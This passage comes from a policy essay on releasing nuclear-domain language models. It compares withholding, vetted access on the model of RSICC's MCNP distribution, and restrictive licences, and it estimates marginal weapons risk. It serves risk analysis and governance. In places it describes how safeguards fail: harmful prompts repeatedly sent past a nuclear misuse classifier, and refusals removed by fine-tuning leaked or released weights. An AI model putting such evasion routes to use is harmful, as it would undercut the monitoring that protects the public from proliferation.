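Secrecy also serves a different purpose in cryptography, where it gives users time to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, after which the findings will be less dangerous to them. A nuclear plant operator can sometimes make a report less dangerous in the same way, by fixing the weakness it describes. But the physics of fissile material cannot be changed, so secrecy about how to produce the material has no natural end date.

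Goldwasser's warning about containment applies more to some kinds of nuclear text than to others. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can rediscover a mathematical result. Nuclear theory is similar, and much of it is already public. Test results and operating experience are harder to reproduce because they require a facility and years of work. No one can deduce a plant's security arrangements without seeing the plant or its documents. Withholding is more likely to work for these last three kinds of text than for cryptography.

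### The cost to honest users

Opponents of withholding mainly object that it burdens honest users most. A student, a small regulator or a historian usually has no alternative, while a state with a weapon programme has its own scientists and can pay to train its own model.

The document withdrawals support this objection. According to the Reporters Committee, the Department of Energy removed seven reels of microfilm with 2,100 harmless pages to secure the nine classified pages in one batch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) describes continuing disruption for researchers at the National Archives, even after the error rate had fallen below a thousandth of a percent. Burr thought it reasonable to retrieve weapon designs but criticised the department for also removing documents with little or no sensitivity.

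The commission's closures affected people who wanted to question nuclear projects. Michael Mariotte, who led the watchdog group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, challenged the 2001 shutdown. When ADAMS closed in 2004, Markey asked how the public could prepare for hearings without its documents. The commission replied that many were still available elsewhere and that it might extend some schedules. It also accepted requests for urgent documents on a case-by-case basis while the database was closed.

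Supporters of withholding can reply that an institute could handle a model the same way, by answering questions or running searches for people with a good reason to ask. They can also point out that keeping a model private does not reduce access to what is already public. A student who cannot use KAERI-GPT can still read public reports and download AtomicGPT. An institute that turns out to have been too cautious can still publish the model later.

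That last point assumes that someone will revisit the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Withholding of Sensitive Information* page describes a lasting change after 2001, in which the agency stopped routinely releasing some types of information that it had treated as public. Officials have little to gain from reversing such a choice, because people will blame them for a harmful release but rarely for withholding a useful model. An institute could reduce this problem by setting a review date when it decides to withhold.

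Keeping a model's weights private protects very little if anyone can read its training text, and honest users lose a useful tool. Withholding is therefore hard to justify for a model like NukeLM, which Burke and colleagues trained on published abstracts. The case for withholding is much stronger for models trained on plant records or unpublished reports, because releasing one could give attackers information they do not already have.

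## The case for controlled access

Keeping a model inside one institution shuts out students, small regulators and foreign safety researchers as well as people who might misuse it. Supporters of controlled access think an institute can let honest users in if it checks who they are, keeps records and can revoke their access. Their precedent is a US centre that has distributed nuclear simulation software to vetted users for decades.

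### Forms of control

The arrangements differ mainly in what the developer can check before granting access and what it can do afterwards.

| Form | Who applies | Who decides | What they can check | What they can log | What they can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on request | A researcher | Developer | Name and institution | Who received a copy | Nothing already sent |
| Research agreement | A researcher, usually with the employer's consent | Developer | Identity, employer and purpose | Recipients, purposes and progress reports | Permission to use the copy |
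| Monitored hosted service | Any user | Operator of the service | Identity, then every question | Questions and answers | The account |
| Industry membership | A company | Industry body or supplier | Membership | Use of the service | The company's access |
| Open model beside a closed one | Nobody, for the open model | Developer, when choosing the training text | The documents | Use of the closed model | The closed model |

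Giving out weights on request is the easiest form of controlled access to run. For NukeLM, Burke and colleagues require only an email with a name and an institution. Under a research agreement, the researcher also promises by contract to use the weights for one project, keep them private and delete them at the end. If the researcher breaks these promises, the developer can withdraw permission or go to court.

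A hosted service gives the operator much more control, but it costs more to run, and users have to let the operator see their questions.

Industry membership, as with NIVA, saves the developer from vetting individuals, but it excludes academics and foreign regulators, however trustworthy they are.

A developer that has both an open model and a closed one, as KAERI does, vets documents instead of people. This works well if the open model is good enough for most outsiders. Someone with a legitimate need for the information in the internal reports still can't get it unless the institute also offers supervised access to the closed model.

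### Review before release

An institute has to judge how sensitive a model is before it can choose a form of controlled access. US national laboratories already review their staff's papers for sensitivity. *Atmospheric carbon-14 production from neutron leakage in fusion energy systems* (2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has a laboratory release number and a statement approving it for unlimited distribution.

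One simulation study has three levels of access. The researchers offer their input files on reasonable request. They plan to put the files in a public repository if a journal publishes the paper, but the laboratory has to review them first. They cannot share the simulation program itself and refer readers to its official distributor. A laboratory could treat a nuclear language model similarly and decide separately how to release the paper, the test questions and the weights.

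Academic conferences rely more on authors' own judgement. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, includes a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) answered "No". Its benchmark tests how well AI methods predict the behaviour of nuclear systems, including a molten salt reactor, a microreactor and a research reactor. The paper called the datasets benign, explaining that the reactor concepts were "specifically designed for energy production only".

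They are probably right about the datasets, which mostly contain simulated temperatures, flows and power levels. But their reason is weak, because a civil enrichment plant is also designed for energy production. The checklist does not require a nuclear specialist to review answers, so the developer of a model trained on internal reports could give the same answer.

Price and colleagues control access to part of their work, but their purpose is to keep the competition fair. An independent referee holds the test data so that nobody can adjust a method to fit the answers.

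### How two software centres vet users

Nuclear simulation software is a closer precedent for model weights than a report is, because people can run it on problems its makers never considered. Its main US distributor is the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), founded at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1962. According to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), RSICC is the only distributor of MCNP, a program that predicts how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use MCNP for tasks such as designing shielding and checking that stored fuel is safe. It also has military uses, so the Department of Energy controls it under Part 810.

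Each user applies individually. The centre's director, Valentine (2023), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, sets out what applicants must provide:

- the name and postal address of their organisation
- an email address there, since a Gmail account is not acceptable
- every citizenship they hold, and their residency status
- the calculations they plan to run and the purpose
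- any possible use in fuel-cycle work, which the rules may forbid

RSICC rejects requests that give only "research" or "training" as the purpose (RSICC, 2026). Its staff check the applicant's organisation against government lists of barred parties, and each applicant must pass export-control and non-proliferation reviews.

Successful applicants then accept two sets of terms. In RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, they promise that their work has no direct or indirect connection with weapons of mass destruction. The *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* lets them use the program only for the stated purpose and only while they work for the named employer. If they change jobs, they must dispose of their copy and update their registration.

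The controls continue after delivery. If a university installs MCNP on a shared computer, even the administrators who maintain it need licences. The university must check that each user has a licence for the exact version, and it must send RSICC an updated list of users every year. Valentine reports that the FBI and other federal investigators have used these records in several investigations of RSICC's customers.

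Access to RSICC software can depend as much on a researcher's citizenship as on their purpose. A researcher with dual citizenship needs clearance from the Department of Energy's non-proliferation office before using the software on a shared server if either country is not on Part 810's approved list. The 2016 version of the export agreement also describes a departmental policy of reviewing requests from such countries for every RSICC program, including those that Part 810 does not cover.

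Applicants from these countries may also pay more. RSICC charges $940 for an ordinary request, $1,182 for one that needs an extensive review and $1,750 for people who may use the software only on its secure server. Nuclear engineering departments at US universities pay nothing, according to Valentine's 2023 presentation.

MCNP is widely distributed despite this vetting. Valentine (2024), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, counts more than 28,000 copies distributed since 2010. In an earlier count of 23,000 copies, over 27%, or about 6,000, had gone to foreign organisations.

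The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs a similar service, the Data Bank, which relies more on institutions to supervise their own staff. Under the agency's *Rules for accessing Data Bank services*, each approved institution in a participating country has a liaison officer, who must start or validate every request and explain the restrictions to users.

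Institutions elsewhere face a longer process, which the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Non-NEA DB Members* sets out:

1. The institution nominates a permanent member of staff as its liaison officer. Students and visitors are not eligible.
2. The country's atomic energy authority approves the nomination.
3. The country's diplomatic mission in Vienna sends it to the IAEA.
4. The IAEA registers it and passes it to the Data Bank.
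5. The new officer signs the official documents and can then request software, which takes weeks to months to arrive.

The Data Bank does not charge these users. They must not share their copies and must destroy them when they leave the institution. For MCNP and other US programs, they have to apply to RSICC instead.

Even this service may be unavailable to IAEA members outside the OECD. The Nuclear Energy Agency suspended it for them on 1 December 2022. Its *Guidelines for IAEA Member States requesting NEA Data Bank Codes* has a suspension notice directly above a statement that distribution has recommenced, so it is unclear whether the service has resumed. These countries make up most of the IAEA's membership, so a single administrative decision can affect researchers in most of the world.

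### MCNP and OpenMC

Researchers who cannot get MCNP can download OpenMC, which also works by following simulated particles one at a time. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started writing OpenMC in 2011 to study how such programs could run on very large supercomputers (Romano, Horelik and colleagues, 2014, *OpenMC*), and released it to the public in December 2012. By 2024 it had more than 100 contributors (Romano et al., 2024, *Language and design evolution of the OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code*).

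| | MCNP | OpenMC |
|---|---|---|
| How to get it | Individual application to RSICC | Public download |
| Who can get it | People who pass the export and non-proliferation reviews | Anyone |
| Passing it on | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Price | From $940, with exemptions | Free |
| Record of users | Name, employer, citizenship and purpose | None required |
| Main advantage | Decades of testing and feedback from users | Open code that anyone can extend |

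The restrictions have hindered people working against proliferation. *Open-Source Optimization of Hybrid Monte-Carlo Methods for Fast Response Modeling* (2024), a paper on radiation detectors, reports a wait of several months for RSICC software and attributes it to both export controls and a staff shortage. It gives no figures, so the wait may not be typical.

Other researchers have spent time rebuilding some of the restricted tools around OpenMC. *PyNMC* (2026) introduces an open program for simulating neutron counting, a technique inspectors use to measure nuclear material. One of its stated advantages over MCNPX-PoliMi, a restricted relative of MCNP, is that it has no licensing or export-control barriers. *Simulating scintillation detector responses with OpenMC and pyMPPost* (2026) connects OpenMC to existing detector software, partly because MCNPX-PoliMi's licence limits who can use it.

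Restrictions on software may also affect how well general-purpose language models answer questions about it. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes researchers who chose to ask ChatGPT about OpenMC and avoid export-controlled programs such as MCNP. They expected its answers on MCNP to be worse because less information about that program is public, but they did not test this.

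It is harder to tell how much security the restrictions on MCNP provide. In FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the less available the program is, the better. He accepts that it is not a complete tool for designing weapons but thinks some of its calculations could support that work. Valentine replies in the same article that other programs, including one of Russia's own, have similar abilities, though many are less thoroughly tested or less powerful.

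If Valentine is right, controlling access to MCNP mainly denies people its extra reliability and computing features, since they can get the basic method elsewhere. That may still be worthwhile, because a weapon programme would value reliable results. But the benefit has probably shrunk as OpenMC has improved, while applicants for MCNP still face the same checks.

The case for controlling access is stronger for KAERI-GPT than for NukeLM, because KAERI-GPT was trained on internal reports that other developers cannot get. But restricting it would protect little if AtomicGPT could answer the same questions equally well.

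### What hosting adds

RSICC also has experience hosting software. In the mid-2010s it opened a secure server where people could run MCNP without getting a copy. The server was for people who could not normally receive the program, including Russian, Indian and Chinese citizens working in the United States.

FedScoop describes several precautions. The server had no connection to the laboratory's ordinary computers and accepted only plain text files. It held only versions of the programs that users could run but not read or modify, and RSICC had taken steps to stop the programs from working on other machines. Staff also kept a copy of all inputs and outputs, and told users so. Valentine thought this made it unlikely that anyone would use the server for illicit work.

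About 80 people had access to the server when FedScoop reported on it. Two Russians were using it to study the health effects of the Chernobyl accident. Members of ITER, an international fusion project, had previously sent their work to someone at Oak Ridge to run, so correcting a simple error took much longer. Lyman doubted that there was enough demand to justify the server and wanted the government to identify uses that would make a dramatic difference to health and safety.

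Monitoring a chatbot is harder because people can ask it about anything, in any words. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against proliferation, developed a classifier for this purpose. This AI system separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine or policy.

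The NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to write hundreds of artificial ones. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined it in several rounds.

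In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are enough to work out roughly what share of the prompts, *h*, was harmful:

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

*h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 73%

Anthropic does not give the exact number of prompts. If there were 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

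Zero false alarms among 81 harmless prompts does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance of seeing no errors in 81 is (1 − *p*)^81. A common approximation for the highest rate still consistent with such a result, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of trials:

3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%

A larger test would narrow the range. With 900 prompts in the same proportions, the limit would be about 1.2%.

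A false-alarm rate of 3.7% could cause serious problems because most nuclear conversations are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations were harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag nearly 3,700 harmless ones, or about 39 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower, but the published test is too small to show this.

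When a classifier misses a harmful prompt, the operator fails to block that answer but may still catch the user through other prompts. If each harmful prompt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who sent ten would have a 41% chance of getting at least one through. The classifier would almost certainly flag some of the others, though, and the operator could then investigate the account. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once may work again.

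Anthropic now runs the classifier on some of Claude's conversations. It has flagged conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, which another system identified as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. It also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic considers this evidence that the classifier works in practice, but has not published error rates from real use or said how many real attempts at misuse it has found.

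Anthropic is making the approach available to other AI companies, which could help a nuclear institute that wants to host a model. The institute would still have to adapt it. Nearly all the model's users would be asking about nuclear technology, so false alarms would mostly interrupt legitimate work. The classifier is also designed to detect weapons development, while the main danger from a model trained on plant records may be sabotage. The classifier works only while the model stays on the institute's server.

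### Leaks, delays and exclusion

Critics doubt that controlled access stops determined people. An email form like NukeLM's checks very little, since anyone can give a false name or use a real university address for a hidden purpose. RSICC's process is much stricter, but staff still depend on applicants to describe their plans honestly. Defenders of controlled access can reply that a false statement, unlike an anonymous download, leaves a record that investigators can pursue.

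Recipients can also leak their copies. In the best-known case among language models, Meta began giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. A nuclear model would attract fewer people, so a leak might be less likely, but a single recipient could still make the weights public.

RSICC's record looks better, although the evidence comes from RSICC itself. In a 2023 presentation, Valentine claimed that RSICC had distributed more than 150,000 packages "without issue". RSICC cannot see what users do with their copies, so it might not know about a leak. Valentine also mentioned the federal investigations of customers but did not give the outcomes.

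The rules can also change after copies have been distributed. In February 2023, the Department of Energy placed every version of SCALE, a set of programs for nuclear safety analysis, under Part 810. RSICC distributed more than 10,000 copies between 2010 and June 2023. The department could restrict new requests and tell existing users about their duties, but it could not retrieve every copy. This is a good reason to host a sensitive model rather than release its weights.

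Vetting can also be slow, and applicants may not know why a reviewer refused them. Valentine's figures count the packages RSICC sends, not the requests it rejects, so they do not show whether its decisions are consistent. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* reports that commercial exporters waited an average of 130 days for specific authorisations under Part 810 in the 1990s, and later more than a year. The institute represents companies that want faster approvals, and these requests were not for software, but a foreign researcher who needed a specific authorisation for a model might face a similar delay.

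An institute could reduce these problems by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and giving reasons for refusals. RSICC already gives examples of acceptable purposes. The cost of reviewers is harder to avoid, especially for a university team with one small model, but several developers could share a centre like RSICC, which already has trained staff and a process for checking users.

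The burden on researchers in poorer countries is the hardest to justify. South Africa is the only African country among the 23 recipients in Valentine's 2023 presentation. It received 150 packages over about a decade, compared with 44,381 for the United States. Much of this gap must reflect the number of nuclear engineers in each country, and the figures do not show how many African applicants RSICC refused. Still, a fee of $940 or more and a process that involves a diplomatic mission are serious obstacles for many university departments.

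Sara Pozzi, a professor at the University of Michigan, told FedScoop that foreign students in a class on radiation shielding also had trouble getting MCNP. Some used Geant4, an open toolkit that often gave similar results but took much longer to run. The IAEA supports open alternatives through its ONCORE network, which is meant partly for developing countries and those new to nuclear power. It notes that these countries may not easily get such tools otherwise. Researchers have used OpenMC to model a research reactor in Nigeria.

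If open models were trained on public nuclear text, an institute could limit vetting to the few people who need a model trained on its unpublished reports. It could offer a hosted service to those whose nationality prevents them from receiving the weights. The institute would have fewer applications to review, and applicants it refused could still use an open model.

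## Whether licence terms can limit how a released model is used

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer choose who gets them, but it can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses. A nuclear institute that does this can pass on only the rights it has. Other people may own parts of the training text, and the maker of the base model may have set its own conditions.

### Who owns the training text

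US government employees have no copyright in the reports they write as part of their jobs. But contractors run most of the national laboratories, and their staff are not government employees. According to OSTI's *STI and Copyright*, a laboratory contractor may claim copyright in a journal article without asking the Department of Energy, but needs the department's permission to claim it in a technical report. Copyright in a thesis the department sponsored can also belong to its author. In each case the government keeps broad rights to use the work.

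A private company can't assume it shares the government's rights to these documents. Under OSTI's *FAQs*, members of the public may "read, download, and analyze" the documents in its database, but they need permission from the author or publisher to do more. Training a model could count as analysis. Republishing the corpus clearly goes further, and publishing the weights falls between the two. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was in a stronger position when it built NukeLM, because it was working for a government office and may be able to rely on the government's rights.

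OSTI also limits bulk downloads. Its *Website Policies and Important Links* prohibits excessive requests, including automated ones, without authorisation, and offers exemptions case by case. OSTI plans to work with users to understand text and data mining better, but gives no general permission for it. It advises readers to assume that a document is protected by copyright even if it has no copyright statement.

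The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes downloading much easier. On its *For Developers* page, it invites companies and members of the public to build tools on its data. Since December 2025, anyone who registers an email address can use a new interface to ADAMS. The *ADAMS Public Search Application Programming Interface (API)* guide explains how to retrieve the plain text of each document and sets no separate rule on text mining.

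Many of the documents come from companies, which may still own the copyright even when the documents are easy to access. The NRC's *Site Disclaimer* places no restrictions on the commission's own material but requires permission from the original source for anything under copyright. For example, the reactor supplier Westinghouse explains in its *Proprietary Information Notice* that it files two versions of a report and replaces its trade secrets in the public one with empty brackets. It still claims copyright in what remains. It lets the commission make copies for its own work and for public reading rooms, but the notice does not mention copying by anyone else.

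The public version of the report omits the trade secrets, so a model trained on it does not learn them, though its developer could still face a copyright claim. That claim would be easier to make over a generative model that reproduced a page of the report than over FERMI, which only ranks documents.

The terms are less clear for the International Nuclear Information System (INIS), the IAEA's database of nuclear literature. It holds more than five million items from member states and publishers, according to Bales (2026) in *Improving the Quality of Scientific Repositories Using AI*. The IAEA's *Terms of Use* allow commercial products to include the agency's own website content if they acknowledge the source. But its databases are free "for educational and informational use" and may contain other people's material. The terms do not mention text mining, and the IAEA reserves all rights on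 the INIS site itself. A university training a research model on INIS records could be fairly confident that its use was educational, but a company planning to sell a model should ask first.

Copyright law may allow training without the owner's permission. In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained language models on them. The judge in Meta's case stressed that other authors might win with better evidence. A judge in Delaware ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. EU law lets research organisations mine text that they can lawfully access, but copyright holders can opt out of mining by most other users.

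The developer carries the risk in the meantime, because OSTI and the IAEA both refuse to guarantee that reusing their material won't infringe someone's rights. Users of the IAEA's site also agree to cover its costs if their use leads to a claim.

### What the base-model licences allow

The licences covering the Qwen, Gemma and Llama versions of AtomicGPT treat nuclear work differently. Apache 2.0, which covers the Qwen version, allows any use. People who share copies must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they changed.

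The versions based on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 fall under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which Google last changed in April 2026. These terms forbid illegal uses and anything listed in the separate *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. The February 2024 version of that policy has no clause on nuclear or military work, but it bans helping people commit crimes and generating terrorist content. A civil nuclear chatbot is therefore acceptable, but it is less clear how the policy applies to a government's weapon programme, which may be legal under that country's own law.

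Google also requires anyone who shares a Gemma model, or a modified version, to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own terms, so KAERI could not simply release its Gemma versions under Apache 2.0. Google can update the list of banned uses, so an institute that builds on Gemma cannot be sure its work will stay within the policy.

Meta's licence for Llama is the only one of the three that mentions nuclear work. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm", including any use related to "nuclear industries or applications". The same clause bans military uses. Meta kept the nuclear wording in the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, the base of KAERI's Llama version, and in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the policy is part of the contract because the licence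 incorporates it.

This clause may cover only nuclear activities that could hurt someone, which would allow a chatbot that explains reactor terms to students. Or Meta may have decided that all nuclear uses are dangerous enough to ban.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* offers some support for the stricter reading. In one example, Meta says the policy prohibits an electric company from using Llama to help manage a city's power grid, without considering how dangerous the task would be. The example concerns a different clause, on operating critical infrastructure, and Meta adds that infrastructure companies may use Llama for work unrelated to operations. The nuclear clause has no such limit, so a plant that used Llama to search maintenance records might breach it even if the software had no connection to the reactor.

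It is unclear whether KAERI's version of Llama complies with Meta's licence terms. Its name begins with "llama", as Meta requires, but it was designed to answer questions about nuclear science. Meta considers requests for exceptions from researchers and government bodies, so KAERI may have permission. The page for *KAERI-MLP/llama-3.1-Korean-AtomicGPT-Bllossom-8B* does not mention any, and permission for KAERI might not cover a utility that downloaded the model.

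Licences can also restrict use by location. Meta does not license its multimodal models such as Llama 4, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. A French engineering firm could use a product that contains Llama 4 but could not build its own nuclear model on Llama 4.

### Restrictions that a developer adds

A nuclear institute can also write its own restrictions. Apache 2.0 lets people license their modifications on different terms, so KAERI could have allowed only civil use of its changes to the Qwen model. The usual choice is a responsible-AI licence, which lets anyone use and share the weights for any purpose except those it forbids. Anyone who shares the model must pass on the same restrictions. The multilingual language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion were both released under licences of this kind in 2022.

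Licences that restrict how a model is used do not meet the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for software. The definition says a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or restrict use in any field, such as business or genetic research. The initiative's AI definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A model whose licence bans nuclear weapons work would therefore not qualify as open source, even though few people would oppose the ban.

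The rule exists because programmers often combine hundreds of pieces of software, and it would be hard to check a different list of forbidden uses for each one. An institute can still ban weapons work, but it should not call the result open source. When answering whether Llama is open source, Meta describes its terms as a "bespoke commercial license".

A licence also covers only the material to which the owner applies it. Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lets people redistribute NukeLM's software "in source and binary forms", but Burke and colleagues distribute the weights separately. The weights probably don't count as a binary form of the code, because a binary is a direct translation of a program, while NukeLM's weights also depend on its base model and training text. A researcher who receives the weights by email should ask whether they may share them.

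### Who could enforce the terms

Only certain companies, institutions and people can sue a user over a released model. Google could sue over misuse of the Gemma versions of AtomicGPT, and Meta over misuse of the Llama version. KAERI could enforce any conditions it had added, and a company like Westinghouse could sue over its own text. A resident worried about sabotage at a nearby nuclear plant generally could not enforce the licence, because they are not a party to it.

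Google requires disputes to go to the state and federal courts of Santa Clara County, California. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also specifies Californian law and courts. Either company can terminate the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model.

A claim for breach of contract can succeed only against someone who agreed to the contract. Google wrote its terms to cover anyone who uses Gemma, wherever they got it. But US courts are reluctant to hold people to online terms that they had no clear opportunity to see. Someone who received a copy of the model from a colleague, without the notice that should come with it, could plausibly deny having agreed to the terms.

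Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a licence, but it is unclear whether it protects a model's weights. US copyright law protects works by human authors. Developers choose the training text and settings, but software calculates the billions of numbers that make up the weights. If copyright does not protect the weights, users who have not accepted the licence can largely ignore its terms.

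Using a model in a way its licence forbids might not infringe copyright, even if copyright protects the weights. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term relates to one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as copying. A condition on redistributing weights fits that test well, but a ban on nuclear uses fits it less well, even though a computer copies a model into its memory to run it.

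Meta might therefore have only a contract claim against a plant that used Llama to search its manuals. It could ask a court to order the plant to stop, but it would struggle to show that it had lost any money.

The company would also have to discover the misuse. Meta acknowledges that it cannot see what people enter into a downloaded model or what it answers. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict a copy on an isolated computer. Identifying an anonymous user might require a court order for a download site's records. KAERI's public page for the Qwen version of AtomicGPT shows 29 downloads in a month but not who made them.

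Licence terms are even harder to enforce against foreign states. US courts treat foreign governments as immune from most lawsuits, and the exception for commercial activity may not cover a weapons programme. Even if Google or Meta won, the state could ignore the judgment and keep using its copy of the model.

### What has happened in practice

In November 2024, Reuters reported one of the best-known breaches of a model's use restrictions. Chinese researchers, some from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military intelligence work. Outsiders found out because the researchers had described the work in an academic paper. Meta said any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it could not take the model back.

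A few days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta's ban on military work therefore depends partly on who the user is. Meta could make a similar exception for civil nuclear operators, which would remove much of the uncertainty about KAERI's version of Llama.

Meta has also acted against people who distributed a model without permission. After the original LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to websites, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a project that helped people download the weights, but copies remained available elsewhere. These complaints were about distribution, so they are weak evidence that a company could stop someone using a model for a forbidden purpose.

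### Why terms may still matter

Supporters of use restrictions can reply that most users are identifiable and have no hostile intent. A utility or national laboratory has a reputation to protect, and its lawyers will usually insist on following a licence even if a lawsuit is unlikely. Hosting companies can also remove a model after a complaint without going to court, and they often show a model's licence on its page, as the page for *KAERI-MLP/AtomicGPT-gemma2-9B* (2025) does.

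Under the Llama 3.2 licence, users promise to compensate Meta if someone else makes a claim against Meta over their use of the model. An insurer could reasonably ask about this promise before covering a plant's software, although it is unclear how often insurers do.

Use policies can also affect a model's behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers train their models partly to avoid answers that would violate their policies. The model may therefore refuse a request even if the user hasn't read the licence. But someone with the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals. Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids this, but that ban raises the same problem of enforcement.

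These are good reasons to expect licences to influence responsible institutions, but licences do little against the people who cause most concern. Llama's nuclear clause could lead a careful utility to give up a useful search tool, while a weapons programme would have little reason to obey it. A ban limited to weapons work would burden honest users less, but it would be just as hard to enforce.

### One model under three licences

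The table shows what each licence would mean for the same users if KAERI had released identical copies of AtomicGPT under the licences of its three base models. It excludes export law, which applies whatever the licence.

| Situation | Apache 2.0 | Gemma terms | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility uses the model to answer engineers' questions | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden without Meta's permission |
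| A navy uses it to teach radiation protection | Allowed | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden, unless Meta has made an exception |
| A start-up sells a modified copy | Allowed with the licence and notices | Allowed if it passes on the restrictions | Allowed only with Meta's name and notices, and nuclear customers may need permission |
| A weapon programme uses it | No breach of the licence | Breach if the use breaks an applicable law | Breach |
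| Who could sue over a forbidden use | Nobody, because no use is forbidden | Google, in Santa Clara County | Meta, in California |
| Practical effect on an anonymous user working offline | None | Very little | Very little |

The licences make the most difference to the utility and the start-up, which are the easiest to identify and sue. A utility that could not use the Llama version could switch to the Apache-licensed Qwen version, but that version scored lower than the Gemma versions on KAERI's tests, so avoiding the restrictions would mean accepting a weaker model.

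For a model trained on public text, like AtomicGPT, Apache 2.0 has the advantage that civil nuclear users do not have to wonder whether the licence allows their work. The choice of licence would matter much less for a model like KAERI-GPT. If the internal reports it was trained on contained something that could help an attacker, none of these licences would stop an anonymous user from asking the model for it.

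## Whether a released model would help anyone build a weapon

A weapon programme can ignore a licence, so the danger of publishing a model's weights depends mostly on how much they would help it. The useful measure is marginal risk. For one kind of harm over one year, it is:

marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here p₁ is the chance of the harm if the developer releases the model, p₀ is the chance if it does not, and H is the size of the harm. A model could answer worrying questions and still have a marginal risk close to zero, because the people asking could get the same answers elsewhere.

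How much a model appears to help depends on what it is compared with. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on tests and safety that accompanies the model), Anthropic compares its models with the tools people had in 2023. That comparison shows how far AI in general has changed the risk. An institute deciding whether to publish a nuclear model needs to compare it with the documents and models people can get today. These are better than the tools of 2023, so the difference will usually be smaller.

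### What people can already get

Anyone without access to a model trained on published documents can read the documents instead, such as the abstracts used to train NukeLM or the regulatory files used to train FERMI. A generative model can save people time by explaining and combining what they would otherwise have to read, but general-purpose models do this too. In December 2026, the best open-weight general-purpose models were only about three months behind the best closed ones.

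The released nuclear models are much further behind. On KAERI's exam questions, the largest AtomicGPT did about as well as GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. Someone with a current open-weight model would therefore probably gain little from AtomicGPT, whatever their purpose. Yeom and Yu plan to compare KAERI-GPT with more general-purpose models, which would show whether nuclear training still gives an advantage. A small nuclear model runs on cheaper computers than the largest open-weight models need, but a state programme could afford the more expensive ones.

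An outsider can also train a nuclear model from the same text. Jain and colleagues completed NukeBERT's continued pre-training in 54 hours on one rented processor. Extracting and cleaning the text took about four days on another processor, and training the model to answer general questions took about eight hours. The computing took less than a week in total, on equipment available in 2020.

NukeBERT is a small encoder, but the cost is also low for a larger generative model. By the earlier estimate, one pass through AtomicGPT's training text takes the 27-billion-weight version about 8 × 10^18 operations. If a modern data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the time needed is:

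(8 × 10^18) / (4 × 10^14) = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

Ten passes would take about 56 hours of chip time, and such chips rent for a few dollars an hour. A model this large would not fit on one chip during training, so a team would rent several for a shorter period. Withholding AtomicGPT would therefore delay a competent team by weeks at most, and the team would spend most of that time collecting and cleaning documents.

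This argument fails for models trained on unpublished text. A team outside KAERI can rent the same chips, but it does not have the 4,000 internal reports used to train KAERI-GPT. A better general-purpose model may not be a substitute either, because it cannot work out unpublished test results. Releasing KAERI-GPT would give outsiders whatever the model retained from those reports. That might be harmless, since many internal reports are routine, but the low cost of computing is not evidence that it is.

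The marginal risk of releasing a model trained on public text falls as general-purpose models improve. If the model was trained on unpublished reports, the risk can last until somebody publishes the same information or the information goes out of date.

### Whether knowledge is the main obstacle

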